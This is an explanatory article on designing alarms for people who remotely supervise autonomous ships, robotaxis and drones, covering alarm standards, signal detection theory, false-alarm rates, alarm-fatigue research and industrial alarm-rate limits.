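# Alarm design for human supervisors of autonomous ships and vehicles

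## How remote operators are alerted and what they are asked to do

A remote operator supervises, advises or controls one or more autonomous machines from elsewhere, usually from a desk in a remote operations centre. The machines may be cargo ships, driverless taxis or drones. They run by themselves most of the time, and an operator with several of them cannot watch each one closely, so he or she relies on signals to learn when one needs attention. Alarm design means deciding which signals to use, when they sound and what information they give, while keeping their number within what the operator can act on. Guidance on alarm design for refineries and power stations has been published since at least 1999, but designers of ships and road vehicles with nobody aboard faced the problem much later.

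Massterly, a joint venture of the shipping group Wilhelmsen and the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, runs a remote operations centre at Horten in Norway. In February 2026 it began a trial in which one person ashore oversees three ships: the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, owned by the grocery company ASKO. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a technician, Kenneth Vestly, worked the first shift. The centre repeats the ships' own alarms and camera feeds and shows drawings of each ship's layout. All three ships still had people on the bridge, and Vestly worked with them throughout. The project moves the chief engineer's job ashore. Kongsberg Maritime describes that job as monitoring and controlling systems such as power management, ballast water and deck machinery. Presumably, then, Vestly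 was meant to receive machinery alarms, while the people on board kept lookout for other ships.

### Alerts, alarms and messages that are neither

An alert is any signal that draws an operator's attention to a condition. An alarm is an alert about an abnormal condition that requires the operator to respond within a limited time. An assistance request is a question or call for help that an autonomous system sends to a remote operator when it is uncertain or stuck, even if nothing has broken. A status message reports a normal state, such as a stopped pump or a passed waypoint, and the operator does not have to read it.

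Most of this vocabulary, and much of the practice behind it, comes from four documents. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association written with input from people who use alarm systems at hazardous sites. It has a section on unoccupied and remote control rooms. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), an edition of the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2, covers every alarm that a plant's control system presents to an operator. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition of IEC 62682, an international standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted from ISA-18.2. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) is a standard for ships from the International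 Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It sets out how bridge alerts should look, sound and change state.

EEMUA, ISA and IEC write for process plants, and the IMO wrote for a team on the bridge of one ship. None of the four wrote mainly about fleets of moving machines. *Alarm Management*, maritime guidance from the ship classification society ABS, discusses ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 alongside the IMO's rules. In May, the IMO (2026) adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships that also covers remote operations centres.

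The documents define "alert" differently. The IMO uses it as the general term for four priorities. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to life or to the ship. An alarm needs immediate attention and action to avoid a hazardous situation. A warning needs immediate attention as a precaution, because the condition is not yet hazardous but may become so. A caution marks something out of the ordinary that the crew should know about. IEC 62682 uses "alert" more narrowly, for a condition that the operator may need to evaluate "when time allows", as reproduced in OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*. EEMUA also lists alerts among functions that resemble alarms but are not alarms. A shipping company and a control-system supplier can therefore agree on a specification for "alerts" but mean different things by the word.

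There is more agreement on the meaning of "alarm". *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains the ISA and IEC definition phrase by phrase. An alarm must make a sound or show a visible sign, so a limit that only logs data or triggers an automatic action is not an alarm. It must be directed at the operator, which excludes a message for a maintenance planner. It must indicate a problem, so a notice that a pump has stopped on schedule does not count. The problem must require a timely response, and there must be a defined action that corrects it.

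The requirement for a prompt operator response rules out more candidate alarms than any other. exida concludes that a condition should not be an alarm if the operator need not respond promptly. An alarm takes the operator away from another task, which is pointless if the operator can do nothing about it. Remote work makes the requirement stricter because the operator must be able to act from the desk. On a crewed ship, a leaking valve that a deckhand can close by hand justifies an alarm. On an uncrewed ship, it justifies one only if the operator can close the valve by command, isolate the pipe, stop the ship or send somebody out in time. If none of these would help, the danger is just as real, but it has to be dealt with through automatic protection or a different ship design.

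### From detection to return to normal

If a pump on an uncrewed ship loses flow, the cooling water of a propulsion motor may start to warm. An alarm becomes active when a sensor's temperature reading passes the setpoint, a limit the designer chose. The alarm then follows the sequence that the IMO sets for a ship's bridge, which a centre ashore can also use.

An alarm first appears as unacknowledged, sounding and flashing, with a message detailed enough for the operator to identify and deal with the condition. The operator may silence the sound temporarily, but it normally starts again if nobody acknowledges the alarm within 30 seconds. A warning makes only a brief sound. If nobody acknowledges it, it must repeat or become an alarm, in most cases within five minutes.

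When operators acknowledge an alarm, they confirm only that they have recognised it. The sound stops and the flashing light turns steady, but the cause of the alarm remains. The operator then has to diagnose it. For a pump alarm, this means using other readings from the ship to find out whether the pump has failed, a filter has clogged or the sensor is reading wrongly. Similarly, the IMO puts alerts for danger of collision or grounding in their own category (category A) because the person who evaluates them needs the information at the station responsible for that function. If a shore desk relays a collision alert without the traffic picture, its operator can silence the alert but cannot judge it.

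In the example, the operator starts a standby pump and watches the temperature fall. When the condition clears, the steady light goes out and the message moves to a history list, which records when the alarm arose, when the operator acknowledged it and when the condition ended.

The operator has limited time to act. OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms* explains that if nobody acts for long enough, the process crosses a threshold and consequences begin, such as a tank overflowing, a product spoiling or a fire starting. The allowable response time is the time between the alarm and the last moment at which the operator can still prevent the consequence. If the motor would be damaged twelve minutes after the alarm, and the standby pump needs three minutes to halt the temperature rise, the allowable response time is nine minutes. In that time the operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and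 send the command. The handling time, during which the alarm occupies the operator, can extend beyond those nine minutes because a careful operator keeps monitoring the ship until the temperature is back to normal.

An alarm can also be acknowledged and clear without anyone having fixed its cause. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) recounts the near-grounding of the cruise ship Viking Sky off Norway on 23 March 2019, drawing partly on the interim accident report. Between five and nine that morning, the ship's four diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The engine control room crew acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. New oil alarms came at 13:37, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion in a storm close to a rocky shore, with 1,373 people aboard. The morning's 18 alarms would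 have looked resolved in a log, but nobody seems to have diagnosed them together. Porathe instead criticises the protective logic, which shut the generators down to prevent possible damage, apparently without giving the crew the option of running them, at some risk, for the half hour needed to reach sheltered water.

### Three remote jobs and the alerts they bring

Remote operators receive quite different alerts and requests, though they may all work at similar screens. Some supervise ships that sail themselves and step in only when needed. Others answer queries from driverless vehicles, which stay in control of the driving. A third group steers a machine directly over a data link.

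Porathe describes the operator of an autonomous ship as someone who plans the voyage, uploads it and monitors its progress, and who can change the plan, course or speed. Massterly's list of shore tasks also includes maintenance, communication and "exception handling". Operators doing this work receive both machinery alarms, such as the one for the pump failure, and navigation warnings. In Porathe's design sketch of a navigation warning, a chime sounds and a screen appears with an orange border, which marks a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows another ship on the port bow that ought to give way. Pie charts count down the time left before the autonomous ship carries out its proposed manoeuvre, and a line of text explains how the automation has interpreted the collision rules. The operator can click to choose another course or let the time run out. Unlike the pump failure, which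 would not have improved until the operator acted, this situation is handled by the ship unless the operator intervenes in time. Porathe notes that the design depends on the automation having understood the situation, which it will not always do.

Robotaxi companies instead ask remote operators for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) is the company's own account of its remote assistance agents, of whom about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000. The agents respond to specific requests for information from a vehicle's driving system and do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a group of vehicles. The system may use or reject their advice. A request might be about whether a row of cones closes the lane ahead. Such a request is an alert, since it calls for someone's attention, but the vehicle may be working normally when it sends one, and the right response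 is an answer. The consequences of a slow answer also differ, because a waiting car may block a street long before it endangers anybody. Waymo has a separate, US-based team, with its own certification, for complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services and managing what follows a collision. Those events are much more like alarms in the strict sense.

In direct remote driving, steering already takes the operator's full attention, so an alarm is hardly needed to get it. The most important alerts cover what the camera view leaves out, above all problems with the link. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. That delay is harmless when agents only give advice. If someone drove over the same link, the picture would take 150 milliseconds to arrive and the command another 150 to return. A car at 50 kilometres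 an hour covers about four metres in that time, or about seven if the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, before counting the driver's own reaction time. Ships move more slowly and can tolerate more delay, and Porathe's paper includes a joystick that would let a shore operator take over a ship in an emergency. He doubts, though, that people long out of practice at ship handling could manage a fully manual mode, and thinks it might be safer to let them set a heading and a speed or drag waypoints on a chart.

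The connection can be lost in any of these jobs. Equipment ashore has to raise the alarm when data stops arriving, and the operator can't respond in the usual way, by sending the machine a command. A presentation from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2019), on running ferries' engine rooms from shore, lists a communications-outage alarm along with the means of responding to it: duplicate modems, a VHF radio in the control centre and a written procedure for handling the loss. If a vehicle contacts the operator only to ask for help, the failure may go unnoticed, because the operator sees the same quiet screen whether the connection is lost or the vehicle needs no help. Porathe takes it as certain that such outages will happen and that requests for help will go unanswered. The machine then has to bring itself to a fallback state, a predefined safer condition such as stopping or holding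 position, without waiting for anyone. A machine under direct remote driving has to do this almost immediately.

### When one operator has several machines

A ship that raises one alert every four hours takes little of an operator's attention, but six such ships raise one every forty minutes on average, and sometimes two at once. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged one operator supervising six ships on the open ocean. SINTEF's ferry list already includes a procedure for simultaneous problems on two ferries. Supervising several ships can also produce duplicate alerts of a kind that a single ship never does. The IMO asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, but it was considering a single ship's bridge. If a satellite service fails and cuts off three ships, the operator ashore has one situation to deal with, but equipment that treats each ship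 separately registers three.

The operator is also likely to have been looking at something else. Porathe argues that an officer on a bridge who has followed another ship's approach for ten minutes can intervene within seconds, while a remote operator who has been busy with a different vessel will more likely need minutes. This is his judgement as a designer, and he says no precise figure exists because the time depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator was already following it. In the pump example, nine minutes is ample for an engineer already watching that motor, but much less so for someone who must first leave another ship in a safe condition, work out which vessel raised the alarm and recall what it was doing. The ship's own alarm limits are the same in both cases.

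People aboard a ship also notice things without instruments. Vestly said that his shift felt almost like standing on the bridge, but he credited "the dialogue with the crew" and added that it would otherwise be lonely. The crew could still hear a pump labouring or feel the ship slow down, and tell him. Once the bridges are empty, equipment has to detect these things. Even for ferries that keep a bridge crew, SINTEF's list includes camera views for the shore engineers, additional sensors or inspection tools for the gas system, a walkthrough of every essential sensor, and alarm limits adjusted for remote operation. Each added sensor can bring its own limit and alarm, so replacing some of what a person aboard would have noticed tends to increase the number of alerts the operator receives.

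## How false and excessive alerts weaken operators' responses

Replacing a crew's eyes and ears with sensors helps little if most of the alerts are false. Some alerts will always be false because sensor readings are noisy and the designer has to set a threshold for sounding them. Operators judge how far to trust an alert, and that judgment affects how quickly they respond when the danger is real.

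### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, describes the designer's choice of alarm threshold. Suppose a detector checks at regular intervals whether another ship is on a collision course. If there is a hazard, the detector either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is none, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). Because readings from safe and dangerous intervals overlap, no threshold prevents both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

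Signal detection theory separates the quality of the detector from the choice of threshold. Quality, written d′ ("d-prime"), equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. A detector that catches 99% of hazards and sounds in 1% of safe intervals has a d′ of about 4.65. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, which only better sensors or processing can raise.

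Where the threshold belongs depends on how common hazards are and what each kind of error costs. In the simplest version, the detector should sound when its reading is at least β times as likely in a dangerous interval as in a safe one, where

β = (safe intervals ÷ dangerous intervals) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

A miss that causes a collision does far more harm than a false alarm that wastes half a minute, which favors a low alarm threshold. Designers do generally prefer low thresholds and accept many more false alerts than misses, as Wickens, Dixon and colleagues noted in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). But this comparison omits the effect of a false alarm on the operator's response to the next alarm.

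For collision warnings, the threshold also determines how early the alert comes. Jones's thesis on warnings for car drivers, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more often about a hazard that would have gone away by itself. Remote supervision makes this problem worse. Porathe expects an operator who has been busy with another ship to need minutes rather than seconds to respond. If so, the alert has to come earlier, when it is less certain that anything is wrong.

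### Why rare hazards make most alarms false

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because car collisions are so uncommon, the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low even when the detection rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

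An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Let a hazard be present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and use the detector described above. A million intervals contain 1,000 hazards, and the detector catches 990 of them. The other 999,000 intervals are safe, but 1% of them, or 9,990, set off the alarm. Of the 10,980 alarms, 990 are true, which is about 9%. In general,

P(hazard given an alarm) = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)],

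where p is the share of intervals with a hazard, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Detecting every hazard would add only ten true alarms, raising the share of alarms that are true from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold of the same detector can achieve this, but the detection rate then drops to about 94%, if readings with and without a hazard follow normal curves of equal width. Over the million intervals, the higher threshold prevents about 9,000 false alarms but misses about 50 more hazards. That is a good exchange only if a missed hazard does less harm than about 180 false alarms. A collision at sea surely does more harm than that, so without a better detector the designer has to accept that most alarms will be false.

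If each interval lasts one minute, one ship sends its operator about 14 false alarms and one or two true ones a day. Six ships send about 86 false alarms and eight or nine true ones. Adding ships multiplies the alarms the operator has to sort through but leaves the share of true ones unchanged.

Ground systems that warn air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together produce similar proportions of unnecessary alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the nuisances may include some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*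 (2024) covers eleven months in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers judged the alerts themselves and classified 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts as false.

### Distrust, matching and overload

In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make later alarms less credible, so people respond weakly even to true ones. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) warn in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers do not always realise that a high false-alarm rate can lead operators to ignore the automation's advice.

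False alarms seem to weaken operators' responses even when the stakes are high. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, a simulation study for the United States Air Force, pilots responded to missile warnings. As the false-alarm rate rose, they reacted more slowly and more missiles hit their aircraft. The slowing appeared to level off at the higher false-alarm rates. If that holds elsewhere, most of the harm comes from the first increases in the false-alarm rate, and reducing a very high rate to one that is still high may help little.

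In the 1990s, James Bliss and his colleagues reported that many of their participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true. When 75% were true, for example, they answered about three in four. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a poor strategy when people can't check whether an alarm is true and when ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. In this example, answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time, but answering a random three in four would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

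Alerts can overload operators even when they trust every one. An operator who is still dealing with one alert cannot start on the next, so true alerts add to the overload just as false ones do. Repetition can also weaken the response to true alarms. After 18 genuine but short-lived oil alarms, the crew of the Viking Sky could easily have learned to take such alarms less seriously, just as they could have after 18 false ones.

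Operators also gradually lose attention during long watches, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the theory comes from studying people who watch for one kind of signal. In *Vigilance and Automation*, a simulation study with 131 participants, Wohleber (2019) points out that supervising several drones is different because the operator keeps switching between subtasks with help from automation. The decline measured at a single display therefore may not predict the decline in operators who supervise a fleet.

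### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses affect operators at different moments. Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to warnings, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. For example, an operator complies by dropping other work when the alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by leaving the engine readings alone while it is silent.

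In Meyer's analysis, compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance (assuming all is well when no alarm sounds) only on how often that assumption is correct. An operator who has had many false alarms but no missed problems should therefore respond slowly to alarms, yet still not check the gauges when no alarm is sounding.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with 39 student pilots, each flying one simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets and reported on them, searched the camera picture for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures spread over the flight. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group got three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth got one false alarm and three misses. The experimenters called the last two groups' alerts 60% reliable.

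| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Mean response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the camera picture, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

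Under high workload, when the failure came while the pilot was busy inspecting a target, both kinds of imperfect alert left pilots worse off than no alerts at all, and false alarms did more harm than misses. Eye tracking showed that this was because false alarms made pilots slower to act on alerts. When an alert sounded, pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with perfect alerts and 4.0 for those with miss-prone alerts. They then spent about seven more seconds checking the readings before they responded. Misses instead affected the quiet periods, when pilots kept looking at the gauges themselves and so had less time for the search.

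The results come from fewer than ten pilots per group and a few errors each. The group with miss-prone alerts found 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for the group without alerts, but that difference was only marginally significant.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more sensitive test with 32 students, though again only eight per group. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while reading a deliberately awkward gauge that required mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled all 40 failures and gave 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid signalled only eight failures and gave no false alarms.

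Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid and 0.37 for those with a miss-prone one. As Meyer's analysis predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. But false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target with an average error of 243 units, compared with at most 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. They were apparently checking the gauge even though their aid had never missed a failure. The miss-prone group's average error was 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

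Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms at once but may never discover a miss, and so come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Rice and McCarley found the same asymmetry in 2011. For a remote operator supervising several ships, a false alarm from one could therefore reduce attention to the others even after the sound has stopped.

"Fatigue" is a doubtful name for these results because the experimenters told participants beforehand that the aid was imperfect and which errors to expect. Participants may have decided on the first trial to respond more slowly, which would explain at least part of the delay without any effect from repeated alarms. The alarms were also far more reliable than many in service. At least two-thirds of the alerts were probably true in the first experiment, and 56% were true in the second.

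### Nurses and bedside monitors

Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals. A nurse with several monitored patients is in some ways like a remote operator with several ships, since both receive alarms from places they cannot see. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) cites counts of up to 152 alarms per child per day outside intensive care, of which as few as 1% matter clinically. At those rates, a nurse with four patients would hear an alarm about every two and a half minutes, and about six a day would be important.

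Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video recordings in a children's hospital to test whether alarm fatigue exists there. They noted that little empirical data supported the idea, although the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had already named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related events. Nurses responded more slowly after they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but it may also reflect overload, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms is probably busier too.

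*Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later study at a children's hospital that recorded 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Because almost all the alarms needed no action, this median is very weak evidence of how fast nurses would reach a child in danger. Actionable alarms were so rare that even a long study has few chances to measure the response to them.

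The 2019 study looked at what nurses were thinking when they did not respond to alarms. Observers followed nurses on a general ward, who did not respond to 67% of alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), the nurses frequently found that no further assessment or intervention was necessary. In a log, all of these alarms would appear ignored, even though nurses who knew the patients had considered many of them and decided not to go.

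### Controllers who acted before the alert

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, did not find a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts breed distrust and weaken responses to true ones, among working controllers. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the highest false-alert rates did not miss more true alerts, respond later or lose separation between aircraft more often. In many cases the controller had acted before the alert sounded.

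With five facilities, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the most plausible explanation is that controllers watch the same aircraft as the alerting system, often see the conflict coming and can judge an alert at a glance. The alert is a backup for them, whereas in the drone experiments it was the main reason to look at the gauges.

Controllers may also find false conflict alerts easy to forgive. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which sound at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which sound in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. An alert about two aircraft that were converging until one levelled off would be an unnecessary alarm, and the controller can see what caused it. A supervisor has no such explanation for a temperature alarm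 from a faulty sensor on an empty ship.

A remote operator with one vessel and a full traffic picture might therefore respond much as these controllers did. But an operator with six vessels has usually not been watching the one that raises the alert, so the reassuring result from air traffic control probably does not apply. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* also raises the possibility that frequent false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard other warnings that use the same sound.

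### One condition or several

Hospital researchers have not agreed on what alarm fatigue is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. Of the 27 methods they counted for measuring it, 16 were questionnaires or scales and six were observations or direct measurements such as response times. One study reported more alarm fatigue in staff with over ten years of work, while others found less in experienced staff. Such conflicts are unsurprising if researchers are measuring different things, such as annoyance and delayed responses.

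Michels and colleagues propose a working definition of alarm fatigue in which frequent or non-actionable alarms lead to sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitisation or reduced responsiveness. The definition covers the literature well, but it combines a cause, emotional effects and a behaviour that need not occur together. For example, a nurse may feel exhausted by alarms but still respond to every one, while another may ignore most of them without feeling any strain.

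More recent work divides the subject differently. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), based on interviews with intensive care nurses, identifies cognitive overload as a key trigger of alarm fatigue. It describes a balance between the demands of alarms and the support available, which shifts with staffing, patients' conditions and the nurse's own state. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) focuses more on conditioned inattention, in which staff assume without thinking that an alarm is harmless. It describes this as more dangerous than deliberately dismissing an alarm.

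In the 2005 drone data, the worst results came from distrust and high workload together. When the pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure, so distrust by itself did not make them miss any. Workload alone does not explain the misses either, because pilots with miss-prone alerts were just as busy as the others, yet looked at the gauges within about four seconds when an alert sounded. "Alert fatigue", meaning slower, weaker or missing responses after many needless alerts, is therefore best treated as a description of behaviour that can have several causes.

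Better detectors should reduce distrust, but they do less for an operator who has too many true alerts. Robotaxi assistance requests may cause this second problem. A vehicle that requests help deciding whether cones close a lane usually does need it, so operators have less reason to distrust the requests, but they can still receive more than they can handle. Questionnaire scores, like those from the workload scales discussed later, cannot by themselves show whether a centre's problem is distrust or too many alerts.

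There is little evidence from remote operators. The closest studies are drone simulations. In one, by Levinthal and Wickens in 2005, participants supervised two or four drones, and false alarms were again disruptive. The 2025 and 2026 work described above all comes from hospitals. No ship centre or robotaxi company seems to have published how often its operators ignore alerts, or how their response times change after a run of false ones.

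### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

When an alarm sounds, the operator knows only how often that alarm has been correct, although ignoring it may look like negligence after an accident. Responding makes sense if the probability that the alarm is true, multiplied by the harm a response would prevent, exceeds the burden of responding, which includes whatever the operator leaves undone elsewhere in the meantime. If 9% of alarms are true, the harm has to be about 11 times the burden, as it is for almost any hazard to a ship. If only one in 235 is true, the harm has to be 235 times the burden.

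Operators can usually check whether an alarm is true before deciding how to respond. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did so, reporting a failure after 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones. If they had responded to a fixed share of alarms at random, the two rates would have been about the same. Checking took time, and they still detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe cite a related result from Sorkin and Woods (1985) that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A threshold that is right for a detector working by itself can therefore be too low when a person has to act on its output.

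Checking alarms takes time, which limits how often a usable alarm can be false. If each check takes one minute, an operator whose alarms are true 9% of the time spends about 11 minutes on checks for every real hazard found. Preventing a collision easily justifies that time. At the rate recorded in the children's hospital, finding one real event would take nearly four hours of checking, which is more time than an operator with five other ships has.

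## Alarm-rate limits taken from industrial control rooms

In 1999, EEMUA's guide gave process plants the first widely circulated limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. VanCamp writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that ISA and IEC built on that guide and that the measures had hardly changed fifteen years later. VanCamp marketed alarm software for the control-system maker Emerson and voted on the ISA committee. He nonetheless says that the suggested limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research to validate them.

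### The limits

Most of the figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, on IEC 62682 and on the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. IEC issued a new edition in 2022 and EEMUA in 2024, so a designer should check the new editions before writing any of these figures into a contract. The Centre rates a system that misses the target as "sub-optimal" and one that exceeds the outer limit as "poor".

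| Measure, per operator | Target | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms in ten minutes, long-run average | about 1 | about 2 |
| New alarms in an hour, average | about 6 | about 12 |
| New alarms in a day | about 150 | about 300 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 (ISA, IEC) | 20 (EEMUA) |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% (ISA, IEC) | 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% (ISA, IEC) | 5% |
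| Alarms active for more than about a day | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | 20 |

The first three rows express the same rate over different periods. Six alarms an hour make 144 a day, which people usually round to 150, and twelve make 288. Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity* equates EEMUA's 150 a day with an alarm every five minutes, but an alarm every five minutes is twelve an hour, the rate for the outer limit.

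An alarm flood begins when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes. Under EEMUA's rule, it continues until a ten-minute interval has fewer than five. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the intervals with more than ten. The choice affects comparisons between centres. If four successive intervals have 14, 8, 6 and 3 new alarms, the flood lasts 30 minutes under EEMUA's rule but 10 minutes if only intervals with more than ten count.

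The guides differ most on peak alarm rates. IChemE Safety Centre attributes a figure of 20 alarms in ten minutes to EEMUA, while the equipment maker ABB gives EEMUA's limit as fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Both can be right if the first figure applies to the worst interval in a long record and the second to the start of an upset. A specification that requires "EEMUA peak rates" should therefore state the number and the interval.

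The target of less than 1% of the load for the ten most frequent alarms is hard to take literally. No other alarm can be more frequent than those ten, so meeting the target requires more than 1,000 different alarms to have sounded. A ship that sends 24 alarms a day sends about 720 in a month, and would miss the target even if no alarm repeated. VanCamp's threshold of 20% is more usable for a small system. He treats a higher share as a strong sign of nuisance alarms or misuse, and notes that in many plants ten sources produce about 80% of the load.

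### What 30 alarms an hour measures

Press reports about ships have called 30 alarms an hour the benchmark. That figure seems to come from a measure of how often hourly alarms exceed 30, not from a target for the average. Guy's (2016) student dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, compares plant data with the standards. One of its measures is the percentage of hours with more than 30 alarms, where lower is better.

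An average of 30 alarms an hour would be five times the target and two and a half times the outer limit. The operator would receive an alarm every two minutes, or 720 a day. A ship that averages 25 an hour may therefore look acceptable in a press report but still send one operator alarms at about twice the manageable rate given in the guides.

### Milford Haven and the survey that followed

An explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms among several failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it open.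 The screens gave no proper overview of the process, someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The accident is good evidence that too many alarms can hinder operators in an emergency, but it can't show how many are too many. In 1997 the HSE recommended limiting alarms to "the number an operator can effectively monitor", in a passage quoted by the website Human Factors 101. This principle is sound, but it doesn't give designers a specific limit.

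Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson surveyed chemical plants and power stations for the HSE and published the results in an HSE report and an article, *Alarming performance* (1998). According to Guy's summary of the report, operators in steady conditions typically received about one alarm every two minutes, which was hard to cope with for long. About ten an hour was generally seen as acceptable.

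These two findings support the rough size of the limits. The typical rate, which works out at 30 alarms an hour, was too high to sustain, so it is a poor benchmark for ships. Ten an hour lies between the later target of six and the outer limit of twelve, but the survey gives no reason to prefer six to ten. "Generally seen as acceptable" is also a judgement about comfort. Setting a limit based on performance would require measuring how often operators miss alarms, or respond too late, at different alarm rates.

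Bransby and Jenkinson also collected incidents, which Guy retells. At one site, about 100 alarms an hour were arriving when the operator missed a high-level alarm on a chemical tank, and the chemical overflowed and reached the sea. At a newly commissioned plant, more than 30 alarms an hour arrived in the quieter periods, and 3,000 to 4,000 arrived in the first ten minutes after a shutdown. No plausible limit would permit the rate after the shutdown, so cases like this justify having a limit but don't help to decide what it should be.

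Other incidents had little to do with the alarm rate. Operators at a petrochemical plant accepted an alarm about a compressor shaft but did not report or investigate it. A second alarm followed about five weeks later, and three days after that the compressor tripped. The damage led to another outage and repairs costing £12 million. A low alarm rate would not have helped unless someone had also followed up the first alarm.

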